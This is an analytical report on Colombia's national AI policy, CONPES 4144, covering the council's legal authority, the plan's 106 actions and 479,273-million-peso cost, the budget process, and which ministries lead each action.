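# CONPES 4144: financing, action plan and institutional responsibilities in Colombia's national AI policy

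## What CONPES 4144 is and what its action plan contains

CONPES 4144 is Colombia's national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), approved on 14 February 2025 by the National Council for Economic and Social Policy. CONPES is the council's Spanish acronym and also the name given to its numbered policy documents. *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES, 2025) assigns 106 actions to national government bodies from 2025 to 2030, at an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos. The general objective is to build the country's capacity to research, develop and adopt AI systems and use them ethically and sustainably, to help transform its society and economy by 2030.

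### The council and its secretariat

The council is a committee of the executive branch that advises the national government. A 1958 law created it to direct economic policy, and a 2015 law merged it with a separate council for social policy. *Decreto 1869 de 2017* (Función Pública, 2017) sets out its working rules. All ministers and the director of the National Planning Department (DNP) are permanent voting members. Heads of administrative departments, which are executive bodies separate from the ministries, also vote when a matter falls within their functions. Members cannot send a deputy, and a decision needs half the voting members plus one. Congress, the courts, the regions and the private sector have no vote.

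The list of CONPES members at the front of the AI policy names President Gustavo Petro, Vice President Francia Márquez and 19 ministers. Seven of the ministers were acting, including the heads of the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) and the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias), which share the overall lead on the policy.

The DNP is the government's planning agency, and its director serves as the council's technical secretary. The department handles most of the work on a CONPES document before and after the vote. When at least one member makes a reasoned request for a document, the DNP coordinates the drafting with the ministries concerned. It sets the method, calls the session, checks the quorum, keeps the minutes and publishes the final text. It also runs SisCONPES, the online system that entities use during a document's preparation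 and later to report progress. Under the decree, as published by Función Pública, each entity is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits. The DNP also leads some of the actions in CONPES 4144, so it collects its own progress reports as well as those of other entities.

### How far the document binds

Herrera-Kit and Centeno (2025), in *Conpes e instrumentos de política en la planeación de Colombia*, describe a CONPES policy document as a political agreement among state entities, in which the DNP's continuous follow-up gives the parties a reason to comply. They write that it has no legal or administrative rank and is not comparable to a law, a decree or a resolution. In Colombia, laws pass through Congress, while decrees, such as the one that regulates the council, are formal orders of the president and the government.

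The decree defines the council as an advisory body and calls what ministries take on in a CONPES document "commitments". Ministries must report on their commitments twice a year, with supporting evidence, but Función Pública's text of the decree contains no penalty for an entity that fails to carry one out. The decree therefore requires an entity named in CONPES 4144 to report on its actions, but the entity's promise to complete them rests on the agreement itself.

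In the master's thesis *La presencia del soft law en el derecho administrativo colombiano*, Medina González (2016) classes CONPES documents as soft law, meaning norms that shape conduct without the direct force of a statute. He also argues that they have gained a binding influence in practice and at times displace the traditional sources of law. This argument concerns how officials behave, so it can be true even though the documents lack formal rank. Even then, a citizen or company has no obvious way to compel a ministry to finish an action on time.

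When the plan needs rules that bind people outside the government, some authority has to issue them separately. This is common in Colombian planning. Herrera-Kit and Centeno examined 20 CONPES documents on social matters and found 822 policy instruments, about a fifth of them legislative or regulatory. Thirteen of the 20 documents referred to a new norm or a change to an existing one. The first action in CONPES 4144 requires the Administrative Department of the Presidency (Dapre) to design and implement an AI governance model in 2025 and then formalise it through a legal instrument. Several actions on radio frequencies also depend on MinTIC issuing rules.

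CONPES 4144 also differs from a budget because it appropriated no money. Public bodies need the General Budget of the Nation, a law that Congress passes each year, to spend. The decree requires an action plan to list only "indicative" resources, and in approving CONPES 4144 the council asked the entities to prioritize the actions within their existing spending ceilings. The AI policy is not one of the CONPES documents that the law requires in public finance, such as the council's favourable opinion needed for certain foreign loans to the state.

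Although CONPES 4144 lacks legal rank, the DNP cannot freely rewrite it. Under the decree, as published by Función Pública, the DNP may adjust a CONPES document by addendum if a sector entity submits a reasoned request, and it must inform the council. It may not use an addendum to alter the document's objectives, scope, targets or recommendations; those changes require the council to approve a new document. Section 6 of CONPES 4144, which contains the recommendations, restates only 29 of the 106 actions as requests to named bodies. Those 29 look harder to change than the rest, but the first recommendation approves the whole action plan, so one could argue that all 106 have the same protection.

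### From the 2019 policy to approval

Colombia's earlier policy, CONPES 3975 of 2019, dealt with digital transformation in general. CONPES (2019) listed four problems: barriers to adopting digital technology, weak digital innovation, a shortage of skilled people and, last, the country's lack of preparation for the economic and social changes AI brings. One part of the policy contained 21 actions to create favourable conditions for AI and related technologies. The policy ended in 2022.

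Other initiatives filled part of the gap. A mission of ten international experts worked in 2021 and 2022 on AI's consequences for jobs, gender and the environment. In 2023 the Presidency, the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and the Foreign Ministry formed an informal working group on AI, and in February 2024 the government launched an AI roadmap, which MinCiencias published. But CONPES found that the country still had no formal arrangement for governing AI. It also noted that the government's ethical framework of March 2021 predated the boom in generative AI, and that there were no tools to check whether anyone applied it.

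The government published a draft of the policy on 6 August 2024. Civil society organisations asked for more time to comment, warning that the government was relying on its own official view and risked repeating the failings of earlier consultations. They also wanted a fuller debate on personal data, public bodies' use of AI and its effects on human rights, and regional and gender gaps. The approved document describes participation more favourably, reporting more than 15 technical meetings with 150 representatives of different sectors, which produced over 200 proposals for action. It gives no dates for the meetings, so these figures do not show whether the public had long enough to respond to the draft.

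The council approved the AI policy on the same day as CONPES 4143, the national care policy. *Hacia una Colombia que cuida para que la dignidad florezca* traces the care policy's development through the usual stages. Officials shared a first draft of more than 100 actions with the public and negotiated the action plan with national entities in two rounds. Another public consultation followed, then a preparatory session called PreCONPES and the council's vote. The negotiation determines which entity is responsible for each action, since the entities that will have to carry out the plan help define it.

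### Six objectives, 106 actions

CONPES 4144 has six specific objectives, divided into 25 lines of action. It numbers the objectives and lines but leaves the individual actions unnumbered in the main text, so the figures below come from counting each separate commitment in section 5.3. Their sum matches the official total.

| Objective | What the actions are meant to do | Lines | Actions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
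| 1. Governance and ethics | Settle who steers AI policy and issue ethical guidance | 3 | 6 |
| 2. Data and infrastructure | Improve connectivity, computing capacity and public data | 5 | 30 |
| 3. Research and innovation | Fund AI research and move its results into companies | 4 | 6 |
| 4. Skills | Teach AI in schools, vocational training and the wider population | 4 | 14 |
| 5. Risk mitigation | Reduce harm to security, jobs, privacy, intellectual property, equality, the environment and health | 6 | 21 |
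| 6. Use and adoption | Bring AI into public bodies, companies and the regions | 3 | 29 |
| Total | | 25 | 106 |

The governance objective has only six actions, but much of the rest of the plan depends on it. Besides the governance model, it provides for a national advisory council of AI experts, a strategy for anticipating technological change, and ethical guidance for public bodies and for private organisations. The last action, a strategy to involve local authorities in evaluating and updating the policy, does not begin until 2028.

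Ten of the 30 actions on data and infrastructure concern internet access and radio frequencies. Some of these relate only indirectly to AI, such as a guide to the permits that telecommunications companies need in ecologically important areas and an official statistic on digital poverty. Only four of the 30 deal directly with computing capacity. They include a national strategy for AI computing that runs to 2030 and an instrument to enable or speed up the creation of very large data centres by 2026.

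The action plan contains six research actions, including a joint funding call for universities, research centres and companies, and a proposal to give AI projects priority for tax benefits. The skills objective includes devices for state schools and a review of whether the national classification of occupations should include AI-related work.

Eight of the 21 actions on risk concern digital security and trustworthy information. The others include a strategy to protect workers whose tasks AI automates, which the Ministry of Labour is to design and carry out. The Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, which supervises data protection, is to report every year from 2026 to 2030 on possible harm to privacy. The communications regulator is to run a campaign on gender-based violence committed with AI tools such as deepfakes.

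Under the sixth objective, a single line of action contains 26 of the 29 commitments, most of them projects that each serve one sector. They include an AI tool for LegalApp, the justice ministry's service for people with legal problems; a model that relates land use to demand for drinking water; and a system to monitor wholesale electricity prices. The culture ministry is to write recommendations on AI in museums. Those recommendations and the national computing strategy each count as one of the plan's 106 actions, so the number of actions under an objective is a poor measure of the effort it requires.

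The main text also contains some slips. It still introduces the approved list of actions as a "preliminary proposal" and dates the creation of the expert council "between 2025 and 2025". One recommendation, a request that the Ministry of Education give technical assistance to local education authorities by 2027, has no counterpart in section 5.3. These slips make the action plan in the annex more important, because the DNP uses that version for follow-up.

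### One action taken apart

One action in the plan is a study of radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that mobile phones, satellites and other wireless equipment use. The state decides who may use each band and at what price. In section 5.3, under the line of action on internet connectivity, CONPES assigned the National Spectrum Agency and MinTIC to study how much spectrum AI applications that depend on wireless connections will need.

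The entry lists the agency and the ministry together without indicating which one is responsible for the result. Many other actions are clearer because they name one body and then list those that act "with the support of" or "in coordination with" it. The study must cover both access networks, which connect users, and transport networks, which carry data between places. It must also lead to proposals for faster procedures for assigning spectrum and for a method of setting the charges. The work runs from 2025 to 2026.

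Completing the study would not in itself assign any frequencies, because that requires rules. Between 2025 and 2027, under two neighbouring actions, MinTIC is to prepare rules or initiatives on the technical conditions, charges and selection procedures for spectrum use. The timing would allow the ministry to use the study's findings, but section 5.3 does not require it to wait for them. The study is not among the recommendations in section 6, so it is in the larger group of actions that the DNP may be able to adjust by addendum.

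The remaining details are in Annex A, the Action and follow-up plan (PAS). According to CONPES, this table lists each action's responsible entities, execution period, required and available resources, and importance for the policy's objectives. The entities and periods largely repeat the main text, which breaks costs down only by the six objectives. Only the annex gives the funding for each action and its relative importance. The decree in Función Pública's edition also requires every such plan to include follow-up variables, the indicators against which an entity reports.

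The published policy includes only the annex's title, on page 114, and two searches for the table itself found no copy. This report therefore could not check the costs and indicators of individual actions. For the spectrum study, it could not determine how much money the agency and the ministry set aside, or whether the DNP will count the action as complete once a report exists or only after the two bodies have also proposed new procedures and charges.

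## Where the 479,273 million pesos come from and what they pay for

The 479,273 million pesos are a forecast of what the plan will cost. According to section 5.5 of CONPES 4144, each entity with actions in the plan estimated how much it would need to carry them out. The total is the sum of those estimates, and the only funding source the document names is the General Budget of the Nation.

In its discussion of costs, CONPES 4144 does not explain whether entities included the salaries of existing staff or used 2025 prices for work due in 2030. Two ministries may therefore have priced similar work quite differently. The difference between the required and available resources in the annex would be the amount that was unfunded at the start, but the main text gives only the cost.

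A Spanish *billón* is a million million, which English speakers call a trillion, so the total is about 479 billion pesos in English but only 0.48 *billones* in Spanish. The Superintendencia Financiera de Colombia (2025), the financial regulator, certified an official rate of 4,100.66 pesos to the dollar for 15 February 2025, the day after the council approved the policy. At that rate, the plan costs about 116.9 million dollars, or 19.5 million a year.

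Some summaries of the policy get the amount or its status wrong. *Access Alert*, a briefing from the consultancy Access Partnership, gives a nearly correct figure of 115.9 million dollars but wrongly describes the money as "earmarked". BBVA Research's *Colombia* (2025) puts the total at "$479 million", which is four times too high if it means dollars and a thousand times too low if it means pesos.

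### The cost of each objective

CONPES 4144 divides the total among the policy's six objectives. The shares and averages below are calculated from its figures and the number of actions under each objective.

| Objective | Cost (million pesos) | Share of total | Mean per action (million pesos) | Mean per year, 2025–2030 (million pesos) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Governance and ethics | 634 | 0.1% | 106 | 106 |
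| 2. Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.3% | 9,472 | 47,358 |
| 3. Research and innovation | 11,160 | 2.3% | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| 4. Skills | 18,522 | 3.9% | 1,323 | 3,087 |
| 5. Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.6% | 369 | 1,293 |
| 6. Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.8% | 5,416 | 26,175 |
| Total | 479,273 | 100% | 4,521 | 79,879 |

The data and infrastructure objective and the use and adoption objective account for 92 percent of the estimated cost. The other four objectives contain 47 of the 106 actions and share 38,075 million pesos, about 9.3 million dollars. Governance is by far the cheapest objective, and the government expects to complete its six actions for roughly 155,000 dollars.

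The averages are a poor guide to the cost of any single action. Many of the 30 data and infrastructure actions end in a guide, a study or a report, while others involve computing capacity or satellite images. In a hypothetical split where 20 of them cost no more than the average governance action, the other ten would average about 28,200 million pesos each, three times the mean in the table. A few large items could therefore pull the mean well above what most of the actions cost.

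The governance actions are unlikely to cost the average of 106 million pesos every year, because five of the six were due in 2025 and the sixth does not begin until 2028. The main text of CONPES 4144 does not break the total down by year.

The research line's 11,160 million pesos cover six actions, including one led by the defence ministry and one by the sport ministry. They exclude two research strategies of the science ministry (MinCiencias), on the bioeconomy and on renewable energy, whose costs fall under use and adoption.

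### From an estimate to a payment

The money that MinTIC estimated for the national AI computing strategy, which runs from 2025 to 2030, first has to fit within the medium-term expenditure framework, which sets multi-year spending ceilings for each sector. CONPES does not raise those ceilings for AI, so entities have to make room beneath them. If the ministry decides that rural internet matters more, it can cut the strategy's funding at this stage without breaking any rule.

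Money that gets this far goes into the budget bill for a single year, so funding for a longer action has to pass this stage again every year. The plan started badly here. The official gazette of Congress (Senado y Cámara, 2024) printed the 2025 budget bill on 2 August 2024, four days before the date on the first public draft of the AI policy. The council approved the policy six weeks into the 2025 budget year. At least 19 actions were due to start and finish that year, so they depended on whatever funds the entities already had.

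Including spending in the budget does not guarantee that the revenue exists. When expected revenue falls short of planned spending, the government must propose a separate law to raise the difference. The rules that Senado y Cámara reproduced with the bill allow Congress to pass the budget before it has decided on that law.

Once the budget is in force, the money becomes an appropriation, which is permission to spend up to a certain amount that year. The government can still withhold it. *Informe 1056* (2025), a bulletin of the banking association Asobancaria, lists a decree that deferred some appropriations in the 2025 budget. The government published the decree in January 2025, 18 days before the council approved the AI policy. *Gobierno Nacional anuncia tijeretazo presupuestal a 114 entidades por $9,8 billones* (Murcia, 2026) reported a later and larger plan of restraint, which cut 9.8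 trillion pesos, about 20 times the AI policy's entire six-year cost. The national roads institute alone lost 1.44 trillion, three times the policy's cost. The institute supports an action on using AI to predict damage to transport infrastructure, though the cut need not fall on that action.

MinTIC next has to commit the peso, usually by signing a contract. An appropriation that an entity has not committed by 31 December normally lapses, so an action can lose its money for the year if the tender is slow. After the contractor delivers, the ministry owes the peso and can pay it. At the end of the year, contracts still awaiting delivery become budget reserves, and unpaid bills for delivered work become accounts payable. Both carry over into the following year.

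The Dirección General del Presupuesto Público Nacional (2024), the finance ministry's budget office, reported that by the end of August 2024 public entities had paid 22.7 trillion pesos, or 63.3 percent, of the reserves and accounts payable left over from 2023. About 13 trillion pesos remained unpaid. An action can therefore have a signed contract, and even a finished product, before its money is recorded as paid.

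### Comparison with the earlier documents

People who commented on the August 2024 draft had to judge its proposals without a financing section or a total cost. CONPES warned in a note on the cover that the draft did not commit the government to its actions and investments.

The draft was more ambitious about research funding, with 15 research actions against six in the approved policy. One proposed directing more public money to AI research, possibly through a fund with its own resources. The approved policy creates no fund. A fund would still have needed money from the yearly budget, but it could have kept that money separate from the ministries' other needs. Another action in the draft would have offered grants, soft loans and joint funding calls, but the approved policy keeps only the joint call.

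CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) put the cost of the previous policy at 121,619 million pesos. The new total is 3.9 times as large, without adjusting for inflation, partly because it covers a longer period. The 2019 estimate averaged 30,405 million a year over the calendar years 2019 to 2022, and the new yearly average is about 2.6 times as large. The 2019 total also included spending on matters other than AI, such as electronic invoices, so planned spending on AI itself may have grown faster than the totals.

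The 2019 document makes spending easier to track in one respect, because it breaks its estimate down by entity and by year. Almost half of the estimate, 58,736 million pesos, was for 2020. CONPES also warned in 2019 that entities would meet their indicators only if the budget provided the resources. The 2025 plan depends on the budget in the same way, but the policy's monitoring section does not include this warning.

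### The ministries' budgets from 2025 to 2027

MinTIC and MinCiencias share the overall lead on the policy, so their budgets matter more than most. The 479,273 million pesos also covers the costs of many other bodies, so comparing the full amount with either ministry's budget would be misleading. A fair comparison would use each ministry's own part of the estimate, which CONPES put in the annex in 2025.

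The AI policy's average yearly cost is about one peso in every 8,000 of the 2027 national budget bill, which totals 634.9 trillion pesos according to *¿Por qué el presupuesto para 2027 aumentó $ 59,3 billones?* (Ramirez, 2026). The state as a whole could easily afford the plan, but each entity has to fund its share within its own sector's spending ceiling, and some of those entities face steep cuts.

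Pulzo's *Presupuesto 2027 del gobierno De la Espriella reduce inversión en ciencia* (2026) reported that the 2027 budget bill cut investment in science even though the overall budget grew. Four scientific associations wrote to the new government of Abelardo de la Espriella to object to the cut to MinCiencias's budget, according to El Espectador's *Asociaciones científicas “preocupadas” por reducción de presupuesto para Minciencias en 2027* (2026).

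The bill would have made even deeper cuts to two other ministries with actions under the plan. Villamizar (2026), in *Ministerio Minas perdería 47% de su presupuesto para 2027 y Deportes 44%*, reported cuts of 47 percent for the Ministry of Mines and Energy and 44 percent for the Ministry of Sport. The mines ministry leads five actions under use and adoption, the sport ministry leads two actions, and all seven run to 2028 or later. Either ministry could still protect a small AI project within a much smaller budget, but it would have to choose that project over something else.

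Changes that Congress approved in plenary sessions will not enter the 2027 budget, according to El Espectador's *Así quedó el presupuesto general para 2027* (2026). The resources left out include some for health, debt and investment, according to Rios (2026) in *Presupuesto para 2027 cambia de rumbo*. Spending may be restrained further, because the government's adjustment plan includes a law to reduce it by 2 percent of GDP, or about 40 trillion pesos, as Trujillo Velásquez (2026) reported in *Las carteras con mayores adiciones y recortes del proyecto de PGN*.

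### Whether the money is enough

The associations were defending a ministry's budget, not CONPES 4144. But their concern raises two possible objections to the AI policy, which are that its funding is too small for its aims and that the funding is not guaranteed.

Rules, guides and studies cost little, which is a good explanation for the small governance budget, since most of the products there are documents or meetings. It also explains much of the low figure for risk mitigation, but applies less to the strategy to protect workers from automation, which CONPES wants to include retraining. The risk objective has 7,759 million pesos (1.9 million dollars) for 21 actions over six years, which could pay for designing a retraining scheme but hardly for retraining on a national scale.

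The reply is weaker for the two expensive objectives. The 284,148 million pesos for data and infrastructure equal 69 million dollars, and a single very large data centre normally costs well above that. CONPES only requires MinCiencias to create an instrument that enables or speeds up such centres, so private companies or other public budgets would have to pay for construction. The estimate may be adequate for the action as written but far too small for the computing capacity the policy is meant to encourage.

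The plan calls for a strategy to direct the delivery of devices to state schools until 2030. The entire skills budget of 18,522 million pesos would buy fewer than 23,000 devices at an assumed 200 dollars each, so any large purchase must also draw on money outside the estimate.

The Colombian state also spends money on AI outside the plan. One action promotes an AI tool for mapping informal settlements that the state already has, so the estimate need not include the cost of developing it. Public bodies also buy AI through ordinary procurement. *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a study by the national procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, examines public contracts for technology that includes AI. The 479,273 million pesos are therefore a poor measure of the state's total AI spending. But contracts outside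 the plan do not pay for its 106 actions unless an entity uses them for that purpose, and some contracts in such a study may already be part of the plan.

The stronger of the two objections is that nothing secures the money. It holds even if the documents are cheap and there is spending elsewhere, because even a guide needs staff time or a contract, and an entity can postpone both. The best counterargument is that the yearly amounts are small enough for most entities to absorb if they want to. The plan still depends on how each entity ranks its AI work every year, and the 2026 cuts have made that choice harder.

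## Which institutions lead the 106 actions

Each entity decides every year how much priority to give its AI work, so an action's prospects depend heavily on who leads it. Section 5.3 of CONPES 4144 divides the 106 actions among 27 lead bodies. The communications ministry (MinTIC) leads about a quarter of them. Together with the science ministry (MinCiencias), the planning department (DNP) and the Presidency's administrative department (Dapre), it leads exactly half.

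### Leading and supporting

The lead entity must deliver an action's product. CONPES 4144 does not define "with the support of" or "in coordination with", the phrases it uses for other bodies' roles, so it is unclear whether a coordinating body has more say than a supporting one. Twenty-three entries name only a lead entity.

Supporting roles add a lot to the central institutions' workload. MinTIC takes part in 65 of the 106 actions. It leads 27, supports another 37 and shares one, the study of radio spectrum, with the National Spectrum Agency. The DNP leads ten and supports 42.

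*Uso responsable de la IA*, an ethics guide for public bodies from the Presidencia de la República, illustrates the difference. Its credits list the Presidency's senior adviser on digital transformation, Saúl Kattan Cohen, and four members of the Presidency's digital transformation group. Its acknowledgements list a vice-ministry at MinTIC, another at MinCiencias and the DNP's digital development directorate. CONPES 4144 divides responsibility for its own action on ethical rules for public bodies in much the same way, with Dapre in the lead and those three institutions and the communications regulator in coordination.

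The policy's main text does not total the actions by entity. The table below is an unofficial count of actions by the first body named in each entry of section 5.3. The annex may assign a few actions differently.

| Lead entity | Governance | Data and infrastructure | Research | Skills | Risk | Use and adoption | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MinTIC | 0 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 27 |
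| MinCiencias | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| DNP | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Dapre | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Ministry of Labour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Ministry of Mines and Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ministry of Cultures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ministry of Education | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ministry of Health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Communications regulator (CRC) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
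| Eleven bodies with two actions each | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Six bodies with one action each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 30 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 29 | 106 |

The bodies that lead two actions each are the ministries of the Interior, Defence, Sport, Commerce, Environment and Transport; the National Spectrum Agency; the statistics office (DANE); the national mapping institute; the procurement agency; and the data protection authority, the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce (SIC). Those that lead one each are the ministries of Justice, Housing and Agriculture; the vocational training service (SENA); Computadores para Educar, which supplies devices to schools; and the Caro y Cuervo language institute.

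Assigning two of the entries to a single institution required a judgement. The count lists the spectrum study under the agency because it is named first, although MinTIC is equally responsible. It lists interoperability standards, which let public bodies' systems exchange data, under MinTIC, although the ministry is to write them "together with" the National Digital Agency.

MinTIC leads a large number of actions and shares the overall lead on the policy, but it leads none of the six governance actions. Dapre, MinCiencias and the DNP lead two each, and MinTIC takes part in all six as a coordinating body.

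### The four main institutions

Dapre leads few actions, but they concern the state as a whole. Besides the governance model, it is to issue or adopt ethical rules or codes of good practice for national public bodies in 2025. Between 2027 and 2030, it is to follow these with guidelines on safe and responsible use, along with working groups that include civil society and companies, and training for directors and heads of IT. Dapre is also to set up a data trust, a shared arrangement that lets people move their personal data between services. Its other two actions are a strategy for the public sector's AI infrastructure and a campaign on false information produced with AI.

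MinCiencias leads four of the six research actions. These include the joint funding call, a strategy for moving AI research into business, and regional hubs where companies, universities, civil society and public bodies are to work together between 2025 and 2029. Outside research, the ministry is also responsible for the instrument for very large (hyperscale) data centres and for creating the national council of AI experts.

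CONPES gives that council a broad mandate to advise the government on research, guidelines, policies, programmes and projects. A 2024 draft resolution from the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación, *Por la cual se crea el Consejo Asesor Nacional de Expertos*, sets out how the council could work, though it predates the policy's approval. The president would choose 17 members, each from a ministry shortlist of three. Eight would come from research and academia, five from companies or business associations, and four from civil society. Members would serve unpaid two-year terms and hold four ordinary meetings a year.

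Under the draft, the council would advise on regulation and propose ways to limit AI's effects on employment and keep people in control of automated decisions. It would seek consensus and otherwise decide by simple majority. No article requires ministries to follow its advice. MinCiencias would also act as its non-voting secretariat, calling the sessions and sending out the agenda. The council could bring outside knowledge into the policy, but it would be poorly suited to settling a dispute that involved MinCiencias.

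MinTIC's 27 actions supply much of what the other projects need:

- **Computing:** the national AI computing strategy and regional data and computing centres.
- **Data:** an update of the national data infrastructure plan, an open data strategy, and a guide to synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real records.
- **Interoperability:** common standards and a new arrangement for running the state's data exchange service.
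- **Spectrum:** technical conditions, charges and selection procedures for the use of radio frequencies.
- **Digital security:** models of the minimum protection that organisations need, and standards for reporting security incidents that involve AI.

It also has to train the general population in AI until 2030 and offer public bodies technical help with trials and prototypes.

The DNP's ten actions are more varied. In 2025 it was to design and carry out a foresight strategy to study future trends and technologies that might affect the policy. It leads a study of AI and intellectual property, then regular measurement of AI's effects on those rights, through an existing intellectual property commission. For local government, it is to write a guide to preparing investment projects in data infrastructure and, from 2028, involve local authorities in evaluating the policy. The remaining actions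 include a network of public-sector data analysts and help for companies that want to adopt AI. In addition to these actions, the DNP does secretariat work for the council.

### The sector ministries and the data protection authority

Most of the other leads have projects within their ordinary field. The table gives one for each sector ministry and one for the SIC.

| Lead entity | Example of an action | Period |
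|---|---|---|
| Labour | Study how digital change affects supply and demand for different occupations | 2025–2026 |
| Mines and Energy | Build digital twins, computer models that imitate physical systems, for the energy transition | 2025–2029 |
| Cultures | Plan the use of AI in the National Library and public libraries | 2025–2030 |
| Education | Recommend how the national school tests could assess digital skills | 2025–2026 |
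| Health | Use AI to improve the supply of medicines, with priority for rural and poor areas | 2025–2028 |
| Interior | Prevent harm from AI to ethnic groups, LGBTIQ+ people and historically excluded groups | 2025–2027 |
| Defence | Run workshops in which young people explore AI for detecting organised crime | 2025–2026 |
| Sport | Add AI to the national sports information system | 2025–2030 |
| Commerce, Industry and Tourism | Bring AI tools into the certification of smart tourist destinations | 2025–2027 |
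| Environment | Add AI to environmental monitoring systems | 2026–2030 |
| Transport | Carry out an evaluation for designing an AI road-safety monitoring tool | 2025–2027 |
| Agriculture | Add AI to El Campo Innova, a platform for farm advisers | 2025–2030 |
| Housing | Model land use against demand for drinking water | 2025–2028 |
| Justice | Develop an AI tool for LegalApp | 2025–2028 |
| SIC | Compare ways to keep data protection law up to date with AI | 2025 |

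An institution can lead an action without controlling its outcome. The SIC, for example, can use its study to recommend changes to the legal framework, but Congress has to pass any new statute. The study also involves MinTIC, Dapre, the defence ministry, the general command of the armed forces and the DNP. Some of these bodies handle personal data themselves, so the SIC would be coordinating its advice with institutions that the advice may affect.

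### Which leads the recommendations name

Section 6 of CONPES 4144 restates 29 of the 106 actions as requests to six bodies: MinTIC (11), MinCiencias (6), Dapre (4), the DNP (3), the labour ministry (3) and the education ministry (2). The other 21 lead entities are covered only by the general request to prioritize resources.

Whether section 6 names an entity does not depend on how many actions the entity leads or on whether it appears on the document's cover. The mines, cultures and labour ministries each lead five actions, but section 6 names only the labour ministry among them. The cover of CONPES's August 2024 draft named three institutions and grouped the rest as "other entities". The approved version's cover names eight, including the defence and commerce ministries, but section 6 contains no specific request for either.

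The recommendations also make it less clear who leads the mission on the digital transformation of education. Section 5.3 assigns it to MinTIC, with the education ministry in support, but section 6 calls for MinTIC to carry it out "together with" that ministry.

Item 6c, a request to the education ministry, has no counterpart in section 5.3. If the annex also omits it, the ministry has an approved request but no line in the plan for reporting progress on it. Counting it would raise the ministry's total from four actions to five and the whole plan's to 107, so the official figure of 106 implies that CONPES left it out.

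### Two tests of the division

Computing infrastructure is the hardest case because four institutions lead five actions on it:

| Lead entity | Action | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dapre | Strategy for AI infrastructure in the public sector | 2025–2027 |
| MinTIC | National strategy for AI and big data computing | 2025–2030 |
| MinTIC | Strategy for regional and national data and computing centres | 2025–2027 |
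| MinCiencias | Instrument to enable or speed up hyperscale data centres | 2025–2026 |
| Mines and Energy | AI and big data computing strategy for its own sector | 2025–2028 |

These actions could complement each other, with Dapre dealing with the state's own equipment, MinTIC with the country as a whole, MinCiencias with very large facilities, and the mines ministry with one sector's needs. But the only clear difference between the mines ministry's entry and MinTIC's national strategy is the sector it covers. The entry repeats most of the strategy's description, including the aim of strengthening capacity for large AI models and nearly the same list of design criteria.

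The lists of partners do little to connect the two. The mines ministry must coordinate with nine bodies, including MinTIC. MinTIC's strategy involves Dapre, the DNP and the defence ministry but does not list the mines ministry, although large computing facilities need a lot of electricity. The hyperscale action lists no partner for MinCiencias, even though the instrument must promote renewable energy and careful use of water.

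The timing is also a problem, because MinCiencias could settle the terms for very large data centres before the government knows how much computing capacity it needs. MinCiencias is due to finish its instrument in 2026, but Dapre's strategy, which is due to include a survey of the public sector's present and future computing needs, may run until 2027. Section 5.3 does not require either institution to wait for the other.

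The second case is digital security, where MinTIC leads two very similar actions. One updates the information security and privacy model in the state's digital government policy, with a deadline in 2025. The other updates the national digital security model in 2025 and 2026. Both include recommendations for private companies on the minimum capacity they need to identify and reduce digital risks from AI. Both entries end with the same sentence, a commitment to update technical, operational, human and administrative capacities and provide a roadmap.

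MinTIC leads both models, so a dispute over who is in charge is less likely than with computing. The greater risk is that MinTIC does one piece of work and counts it twice. The models have different names and partners. The first entry lists no other institution, while the second includes the defence ministry, the SIC and Dapre. Even so, advice for companies seems out of place in a model that belongs to digital government policy, and the shared passage may be a drafting error. A third MinTIC action, a technical model of minimum digital security capacities, includes much of the same work, with the armed forces and the communications regulator as partners.

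### Who decides when leaders disagree

CONPES 4144 contains no rule for settling disagreements between lead entities. The Colombian constitution, as Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación cited it in the draft resolution, makes ministers and directors of administrative departments the heads of their own institutions, under the president's direction. MinTIC therefore cannot order the mines ministry to adopt its computing standards. Dapre's closeness to the president may help it broker an agreement, but does not give it authority over a ministry. A dispute that the entities cannot resolve would have to go to the president or back to the council of ministers.

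The governance model was meant to strengthen coordination. In its diagnosis, CONPES found that existing AI forums, such as the informal working group, had no formal instrument defining their scope, their position within the state, or their links with arrangements for data infrastructure, innovation policy, bioethics and digital security. A 2023 decree had also changed the structure of the committees that the OECD had previously identified as coordinating AI policy.

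CONPES 4144 requires Dapre's model to define at least how to coordinate, monitor and evaluate the policy. The evaluation must cover ethical impact, effects on fundamental rights and the model's own performance. The model must also provide for regional representation and for participation by companies, universities, civil society and other branches of the state. These requirements allow a procedure for settling disputes but do not make one mandatory.

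The DNP's foresight strategy must also include mechanisms for coordinating, implementing and monitoring the AI policy, so two actions cover this task. Both were due in 2025, and each institution is a partner in the other's action. They may have intended a single set of mechanisms, but section 5.3 does not specify which action should produce it.

### The debate over coordination

On 21 May 2025, three months after CONPES 4144 was approved, officials, academics and civil society organisations met in Bogotá to discuss the AI governance model. The meeting aimed to identify what such a model needs and the main regulatory challenges it faces, according to Open Gov Week's *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025). It was the ninth session of the Mesa Multiactor, a working group that brings public bodies together with other sectors.

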